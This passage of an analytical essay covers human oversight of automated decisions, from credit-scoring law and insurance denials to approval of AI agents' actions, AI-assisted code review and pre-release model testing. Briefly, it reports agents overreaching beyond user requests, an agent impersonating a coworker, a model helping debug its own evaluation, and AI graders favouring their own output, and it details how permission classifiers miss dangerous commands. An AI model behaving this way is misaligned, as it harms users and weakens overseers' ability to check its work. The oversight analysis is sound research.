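In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. If only the bank's final step had counted as the decision, the applicant would have had no remedy against SCHUFA, the credit agency, and the bank could not have explained the score because it hadn't calculated it.

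Under this test, a low override rate can matter legally even when the software is accurate. Suppose a bank's staff reject 98 of 100 applicants with poor scores. An auditor would check whether the staff had read the files, while a court applying the SCHUFA ruling would ask how heavily they relied on the score. The ruling sets no percentage above which reliance counts as strong.

Britain has since replaced Article 22 in its own law with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so the test for token reviewers is now in the statute. But it also lets organisations use software alone for most decisions that significantly affect people, as long as they tell those people, let them respond and offer human intervention on request. Stricter limits still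 apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

The second change is likely to matter more to a company trying to save money. The company can lawfully remove the reviewer who saw every case and keep a few people to handle complaints. Errors that affect people who don't complain will then remain, as they do with American insurance appeals.

### Lawyers who signed hundreds of lawsuits a day

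In debt collection, American courts and regulators have had to decide how much attention a professional signature implies, even without AI. Collectors sue large numbers of people over small debts and often win by default because many defendants never respond. Federal law bars collectors from falsely implying that a lawyer is involved, and courts have reasoned that a lawyer's signature on a lawsuit implies that the lawyer has exercised professional judgement about it.

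In *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler* (2014), a judge ruled that a lawyer at a New Jersey collection firm had not been meaningfully involved in a lawsuit he spent about four seconds on. The lawsuit, against Bock, was one of 673 the lawyer considered that day. The firm argued that he didn't need to spend longer because software and other staff had already checked the data. An appeals court later sent the case back on a separate question, whether Bock had suffered the kind of injury that allows a person to sue.

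The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, brought similar cases. It alleged that one lawyer at the Georgia firm Frederick J. Hanna & Associates had signed about 130,000 lawsuits in two years, which would leave less than two minutes for each if he did nothing else. The firm settled in 2015 for $3.1 million. The settlement barred it from suing without specific documents to support the debt, so a lawyer's signature alone would not be enough.

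The CFPB took the same argument further and lost in 2018, when a federal judge in Ohio ruled for Weltman, Weinberg & Reis. The firm had sent collection letters on its letterhead although its lawyers had not read each one. The lawyers had checked the clients' accounts in bulk, approved the templates and supervised the process, and the judge considered this meaningful involvement. A letter is less serious than a lawsuit, and these letters did not claim that a lawyer had judged the individual debt. The cases suggest that supervising a system may be enough for routine messages, but not for a document that starts a lawsuit.

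These cases, like those over robo-signed foreclosure papers, punished lawyers and firms for implying they had made checks that they had not. Most of the debts may have been real. Requiring a lawyer to read each file protects the minority who are sued over the wrong amount or someone else's debt, but it makes collection slower and more expensive for everyone else.

### Laws that require a qualified person

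Medicare Advantage rules require a qualified professional to review medical denials. They also specify what the decision must be based on, including the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. In February 2024, CMS told insurers that they may use algorithms to assist with decisions, but may not end a patient's post-acute care because an algorithm predicted that the patient would be ready to leave. They must assess the patient's condition first.

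These rules address the right failure because they cover the contents of the file as well as the reviewer's licence. Enforcement is the weak point. CMS can audit insurers, but Tunheim's ruling shows how hard it is for patients to enforce the same standards, because the federal rules displaced more state law as they became more detailed.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars state-regulated health plans and insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on the grounds of medical necessity. The software must consider the patient's own history and circumstances, not just data about groups of patients. Insurers must periodically review its performance and let regulators inspect it. The rule that only a health professional may deny care was already law, and Drozd applied it to Cigna in a lawsuit that began before SB 1120 existed.

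Other states have since written laws that are closer to a description of good review:

- **Texas** has since September 2025 barred the companies that review treatment requests from using automated systems to make denials, even in part, and its insurance department may audit their use.
- **Arizona** has since July 2026 required a medical director to review each medical denial individually and exercise independent judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source.

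Arizona's wording would plainly prohibit a physician from signing fifty unopened files in ten seconds, but it would be harder to apply to one who opens each file, glances at it and agrees with the software. None of these laws sets a minimum time per case or prohibits targets like naviHealth's. Federal law also overrides them for Medicare Advantage, and states generally can't regulate plans in which an employer pays its workers' medical bills itself.

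### What the EU requires of systems and platforms

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them support. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera to a database, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

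High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, so the Act would cover a European scheme like Robodebt if its software met the Act's definition of AI. For private health insurance, the list includes pricing and risk assessment but not decisions on claims. A private insurer's version of PxDx might therefore fall outside the list, though Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply.

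The oversight duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were not ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start date to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. There is therefore no record yet of how regulators will judge whether an overseer had enough time or authority to be effective.

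The EU's Digital Services Act, which already applies, lets online platforms remove posts without a person approving each removal. If a user complains, however, the platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Very small companies are exempt.

That rule is hard to reconcile with the volume of complaints. Spending one minute of human attention on each of the 165 million decisions that users contested would take 2.75 million hours, or a year of full-time work for about 1,600 people. Platforms may be able to comply with far fewer people because the rule requires "supervision", and one employee could supervise software that handles thousands of complaints. The law also requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. If a platform handles millions of posts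 a day, regulators would learn more from a reliable error rate than from an assurance that someone supervised the complaints.

### Green's case against requiring a human

Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, argues that laws like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight. His first objection is that the policies rely on people to recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which experiments mostly find they can't do reliably.

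His second objection is that officials who assume a person will catch an algorithm's errors can justify buying one that would be unacceptable on its own. When it harms someone, the agency and the vendor can protect themselves by blaming the employee who approved the output, although that employee could do little to prevent the harm.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show with evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan before the agency went ahead.

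Parts of this argument fit the evidence well. Australia's aged-care delegates sign funding decisions that they cannot change, and Poland's government could cite counsellors who were free to correct its software but rarely did. The evidence about people's ability to correct algorithms is more mixed. Allegheny County's hotline workers were less likely to follow risk scores when the scores were faulty, and the best judges beat the algorithm, apparently because they used information it lacked. These findings support Green's demand for evidence about each form of oversight, but they don't justify a general presumption that people add nothing.

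A requirement for a human decision is also useful in court, even when the review is poor. The patients suing Cigna and UnitedHealth could obtain the companies' files only because somebody had promised, or a law required, that a professional would decide. If insurers could openly let software deny claims, the patients would have to prove that the software was unreasonable, and Tunheim held that Medicare law had displaced that argument. Green might reply that these lawsuits have taken years and still haven't established whether any denial was wrong.

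Blame doesn't always fall on the reviewer. The patients sued the insurers, not the physicians who signed, and FinCEN fined a senior U.S. Bank executive rather than the investigators who worked under the alert caps. Blame is more likely to shift downwards inside an organisation, where outsiders can't see it, as when naviHealth fired a case manager partly for missing a target based on its software's predictions.

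The main problems with Green's alternative are cost and delay. A benefits office can't run a trial as large and slow as MASAI for every new tool, and waiting also harms people if the tool is better than current practice. Most agencies could run a smaller test on a few hundred cases with planted errors, and such a test would have exposed the flaw in Robodebt's averaging rule within weeks.

### Which failures each kind of rule could catch

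Besides a person's presence, laws can require time, authority, records or measured results, each of which addresses a different way that human review shrinks.

| What the rule requires | Failure it could catch | Failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides | Michigan's fraud findings issued by software alone | Cigna's batch signatures |
| A minimum time per case | Batch signatures, four-second lawsuit reviews | naviHealth's target for lengths of stay |
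| Authority to disagree without penalty | naviHealth's target, Australia's locked funding tool | Reviewers with no time to read the file |
| Records of what the reviewer examined | Unopened files, Uber's unexplained decisions | A carefully documented wrong decision |
| Measured error rates from random samples | U.S. Bank's missed cases, wrongful denials that nobody appeals | Very rare errors, and harm done before the results arrive |

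A minimum review time is easy to check, but a physician could let the clock run while doing something else. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, requiring two minutes per denial would add only $5 to the cost of refusing a claim, so an insurer that saves $135 by refusing it would still gain. The rule would also waste time on duplicate claims that need only a glance. Regulators would do better to investigate reviewers whose times are implausibly short than to set a minimum for everyone.

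A reviewer's authority to disagree is harder to verify because the pressure not to may never appear in writing. A regulator can look for that pressure where Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to search, such as in performance targets and disciplinary records. Record-keeping rules can also discourage disagreement, as Poland's did. Requiring a short note of the decisive facts in every denial would treat agreement and disagreement equally, though it would take more staff time.

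Measuring results by checking a sample of decisions covers the most failures, including cases that software never sends to a person. No rule about reviewers could have helped U.S. Bank's investigators find the transactions they weren't shown. However, sampling can't replace an individual's right to a decision, because an insurer with a 1% error rate may still have wrongly refused the patient who is complaining. Sampling also requires an agreed standard of correctness and an auditor whom the organisation can't dismiss.

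A rule based on results would also permit savings that do no harm. A law requiring two radiologists to read every mammogram would have prohibited the cut in readings that the MASAI trial found safe. If the law instead limited the rate of missed cancers, a clinic could drop the second reading for low-risk images, but would have to restore it if the rate exceeded the limit.

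## Human review of frontier AI systems

Laws on automated decisions mostly protect patients, borrowers and workers whose cases software decides. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, also writes programs and operates computers, so people have to check this work as well as its decisions. The main reviewers are users of AI agents, who may have to approve an agent's actions one by one; developers at software companies, who review code written by AI; and staff at AI companies, who judge the results of safety tests before their company uses or releases a new model.

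| | Agent's actions | AI-written code | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for review | The user, in time and interruptions | The company that employs the developers | The AI company, in salaries, computing power and delayed sales |
| Who bears an error | The user, and anyone whose data the agent can reach | The company and its customers | The AI company, its customers and the public |
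| How review shrinks | Fewer actions reach a person, who spends less time on each | Fewer changes reach a person, who spends less time on each | Testers get less time, and leaders can reject their advisers' recommendations |

### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, runs commands on its user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later rate of 97%.

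Like any override rate, the 3% rate here doesn't show whether users were reading the prompts, because most commands are harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed before starting work, but people often reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they have spotted a danger.

To measure reviewers' attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the AI classifier in "auto mode", which approves or blocks actions in place of the user.

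| | AI check blocked it | AI check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the AI check caught 89%. Adding the testers to the AI check would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, a gain of less than 1% of the dangerous commands. The testers also caught a smaller share of the commands that the AI missed (5%) than of those it blocked (15%). The six commands that only the testers caught are too few to be sure, but the same commands may have been hard for both people and software to catch.

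Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Turan had assumed such a decline when simulating a tiring reviewer. The AI check's catch rate didn't change.

These were paid testers in an artificial environment, with no project of their own to lose. A developer working on a company's live database might read more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it says business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes.

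Its evidence from real use also favors auto mode over manual approval, but is weaker. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI graded the harm, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves.

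The rule for when review pays suggests that a person's attention is worth having where mistakes would be expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's time costs $75 an hour and one command in 10,000 would cause $5,000 of damage. A five-second glance costs about 10 cents, but at the testers' catch rate it prevents only 7 cents of damage on average. If the damage would be $500,000, the same glance prevents almost $7, and a careful 20-second reading that catches 80% of dangerous commands prevents $40 for 42 cents. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

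Many users had already cut back on reviewing commands themselves. By June 2026, almost half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Auto mode adds a check for these users, but Anthropic concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who read every prompt.

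### How experienced users supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people's supervision changed as they gained experience, using data from before auto mode became the default. New users let Claude Code run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions behind them, this rose to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between Claude Code starting and stopping.)

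In Baum and Laux's terms, these users changed from a gate that must open before anything happens to a switch that can redirect a process already under way. Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, but users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections, and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user who steers the work well in these ways may still overlook a dangerous command.

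Anthropic examined nearly a million actions that its models took through other companies' software. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. The figures rely on Claude's classification of the actions. Anthropic also couldn't see whether a customer's staff checked the results later, so the true level of supervision may be higher.

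### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Developers usually submit a change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. In June 2025 a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

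The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 by April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of developers grew too, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times.

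The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Reviews in which a person wrote a comment fell from 39% of pull requests to 21%. For every 1,000 pull requests before the change, the figures imply roughly the following:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 390 | 650 |
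| A person approved without comment | 500 | 1,460 |
| No person reviewed | 110 | 990 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but they couldn't keep up with the volume, and the number of changes that nobody looked at rose ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved twice as many. A silent approval may mean that the reviewer read a good change and had nothing to add, or that they didn't read it.

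Reviewers at this company checked AI-written code at least as closely as other code. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to completion. Scrutiny fell for all code because of the extra volume.

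Public projects show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted code and to 46% for other code. Reviewers may have had less time for everything, as judges did when immigration appeals rose sharply. Automated reviewers may also have dealt with some problems before a person looked.

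Review can be even less thorough in open-source projects, where volunteers do much of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests made with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the existing code submitted about two-thirds of the AI-assisted pull requests, and projects approved their work faster and with less scrutiny than core members' work. Some of these changes may have been trivial.

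### What reversions miss

A reversion is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one caused a problem. The share of reversions fell slightly at the company in He and colleagues' study. It should have risen if weaker review had let through many more bad changes. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix within two weeks of an AI-written change than to submit a new feature. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they don't rule out slower harm.

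The share of pull requests that were reverted fell, but the number of reversions rose. Each developer's reversions rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, while their pull requests rose to 1.8 times. The number of developers also grew, so total reversions rose even more. This matters because customers are affected by the total number of failures.

Reversions also resemble appeals, because they include only errors that somebody noticed and chose to undo. A developer may patch a faulty change instead of reversing it, and if someone else writes the patch, He and colleagues' check on follow-up fixes misses it too. A security hole may stay in the program until an attacker finds it. Working code that nobody understands may cause no reversions for years, then slow every later repair. Review also used to spread knowledge of the code among colleagues, so fewer people may now be able to recognise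 a bad change.

The company could learn more from a blind audit of a random sample of changes that no person reviewed. If the auditors found few serious defects, the company would have good reason to keep the new system. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside targets for output, and decide in advance which changes can skip human review.

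### Testing a model before release

AI companies test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and for misbehaviour, such as breaking rules to finish a task. People then decide whether the results are good enough. As with Meta's reviews of new features, there are few enough launches that a company can afford many hours of work on each. The bigger expense is delay. Fifty testers who cost $300,000 a year each cost $1.25 million a month, but if a new model would bring in $10 million a day, another month of testing postpones $300 million of sales. (These figures are invented.)

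In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week for safety checks on a coming model, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automation can make a short test as thorough as a longer one, but only for dangers that testers already know how to look for.

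In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that staff working under time pressure had used the model to debug the software that was evaluating it. Anthropic acknowledged that a model with unintended goals could influence its own evaluation this way.

The power to stop a release also matters. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards but can't stop a release by itself. The company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can accept or reject the group's advice. They are also responsible for the company's sales, though they won't necessarily put sales first.

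### When AI companies accept the cost

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was public by mid-November, so the decision seems to have cost OpenAI only some weeks of sales.

That month OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to document a model's safety before continuing some kinds of advanced training. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out required reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before its release. The earlier review matters because a model can do damage inside the company before any customer can use it. OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it needs during development, according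 to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI said it would not pass this cost directly to customers.

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay mainly gives the company time for research and security work, so it is evidence that Anthropic will give up time for safety, but not that people will review each test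 more closely.

In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's steps welcome but insufficient, and argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement would probably be necessary. If that is right, slowing down could be expensive for Anthropic and still do little for everyone else.

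These decisions are consistent with the argument that firms underpay for review, because a firm may also benefit from caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead, but also that responsible practices help it recruit and put pressure on competitors to follow. A serious accident could also lead to lawsuits and new laws. The company's own loss from an error, L, can therefore be large enough to justify expensive precautions and still be much smaller than the harm to the public.

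The companies made all of these choices themselves and could reverse them, though outside assessors make that somewhat harder. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The company's rules for them cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Assessors who can publish what they find are harder for a company to ignore, even if they can't block a release.

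### AI as the reviewer

As output grows, AI is taking over more of the checking. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed and interviewed developers and found that only 1% had never used AI in code review. Most used it as an aid, with 79% asking it to help them understand a change or guide their review. A quarter used it to decide which parts of a change needed their attention. If the AI picks the wrong parts, this can hide errors, as a bank's alert caps can. The interviews suggest that developers turned to AI because they had too many changes to review.

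An AI reviewer doesn't tire after 50 prompts, and it can read everything. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed attempts by teams of AI agents to complete tasks. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the attempt failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A separate reviewer that read the record might therefore have caught many of these errors without any special expertise. But Wang and colleagues looked only at failures, so they can't tell how many successful attempts such a reviewer would have stopped by mistake. They also relied on an AI to analyse the records.

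Anthropic's permission check had to balance the same two kinds of error. It works in two stages. A fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the first has flagged. Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
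|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage spared users about 810 needless blocks per 10,000 actions, but let through more overreaching actions. The test included only 52 overreaching actions, so the true share missed could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since improved the check. The check's 89% catch rate in the later experiment was for clearly dangerous commands, which are easier to recognise.

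In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A request to "clean up" a pull request, for example, doesn't necessarily permit an agent to overwrite its history. Only the user knows what they meant, which fits the experiments in which people contributed most when they had information that the software lacked. A well-designed system would therefore ask the user when permission is unclear and leave routine commands to the AI check. Claude Code already asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

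Willison, an independent software developer, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't make them safe, but points out that the AI check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. The check's mistakes may also be more uniform than people's. If a thousand tired users see the same bad command, a few will probably stop it and may report it, whereas a command that one classifier misses may get past everyone who relies on it.

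AI reviewers are less reliable when they judge quality. Language models used as graders tend to favour their own output. A company that asked a model to choose between a report the model had written and a better one by an employee could end up with the worse report and a record that a reviewer had approved it.

This problem is more specific than Catalini and colleagues' warning that one AI may miss the same errors as another, because the model may reject the better answer even when it is available. It doesn't follow that AI will misjudge whether a command deletes a database, which is a narrower question with a clearer answer. An organisation has to test an AI reviewer on the task it will do, using errors that people have identified independently. Using a second AI to mark the test would bring back the same problem.

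### Where the comparison with insurance and welfare holds

The software company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, the same problem an insurer has when requests grow faster than its medical staff. Like organizations in other fields, it responded by sending fewer cases to people and accepting quicker approvals.

Rare errors are a problem for testers as well as reviewers. If 3,000 test actions produce no dangerous one, the true rate could be as high as about one in 1,000. An agent service that handles a million actions a day could then produce up to 1,000 dangerous ones daily. Insurers can estimate their error rates by rereading old files, but an AI company has no past cases for a model it has just built, and the previous model's record may be a poor guide.

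Part of the harm also falls on outsiders, but the incentive differs. An insurer can profit from wrongly refusing a claim, while an AI company gains nothing when its agent deletes a customer's database. The AI company gains from selling a faster agent or releasing a model sooner, so it has a reason to check too little but no reason to prefer wrong answers to right ones. The comparison with PxDx or Robodebt is therefore too harsh.

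Software is also easier to check than most insurance decisions, because people can run a program and see whether it works. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call software an exception for this reason in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. An insurer can't find out whether a patient needed three weeks of rehabilitation by rerunning the decision. Good automated tests can therefore replace some human review of code without reducing safety, though the hidden defects that programmers missed in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment had passed the supplied tests.

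### Where it breaks down

When an insurer refuses to pay for a hospital stay, the patient is notified and can appeal, but no one is notified when a company releases a model after a week of tests or a developer approves a faulty change without reading it. A customer whose data leaks a year later may never learn that an AI wrote the code. Insurance appeals miss most errors, but they help some patients and have led to lawsuits and audits. Without appeals, someone has to look for errors deliberately, by sampling unreviewed changes or letting outsiders repeat the tests.

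Some errors can't be undone. Australia could refund most of the money it wrongly collected under Robodebt, but it couldn't reverse the distress it had caused. Wang and colleagues describe an AI agent whose task, in a simulated company, was to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where a file was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have changed the account's name back. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failures they assessed.

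Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample of other companies' software appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 in a million. Most were probably as minor as sending an email. For the serious ones, a later audit can improve the system but can't repair the damage, so a person or a reliable check has to screen them beforehand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cited by Reid and colleagues, warns that people have fewer chances to intervene when an agent fails. An organisation with little time for human review would do best to use it on this small group of actions, provided its software can recognise them.

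The comparison is weakest when the reviewer isn't able to judge the work. Cigna's medical directors were qualified to judge the claims they signed, and could have done so with more time. But more time doesn't help someone who can't follow an AI's argument or predict what a new model will do. Reid and colleagues note that checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner, and that a long-range plan has no known correct answer to check it against. In such cases review can fail even if the organisation employs enough reviewers, gives them every case and welcomes their disagreement. Restoring the budget would not be enough. The organisation would need better ways to check the work, or would have to limit what it lets the AI do.
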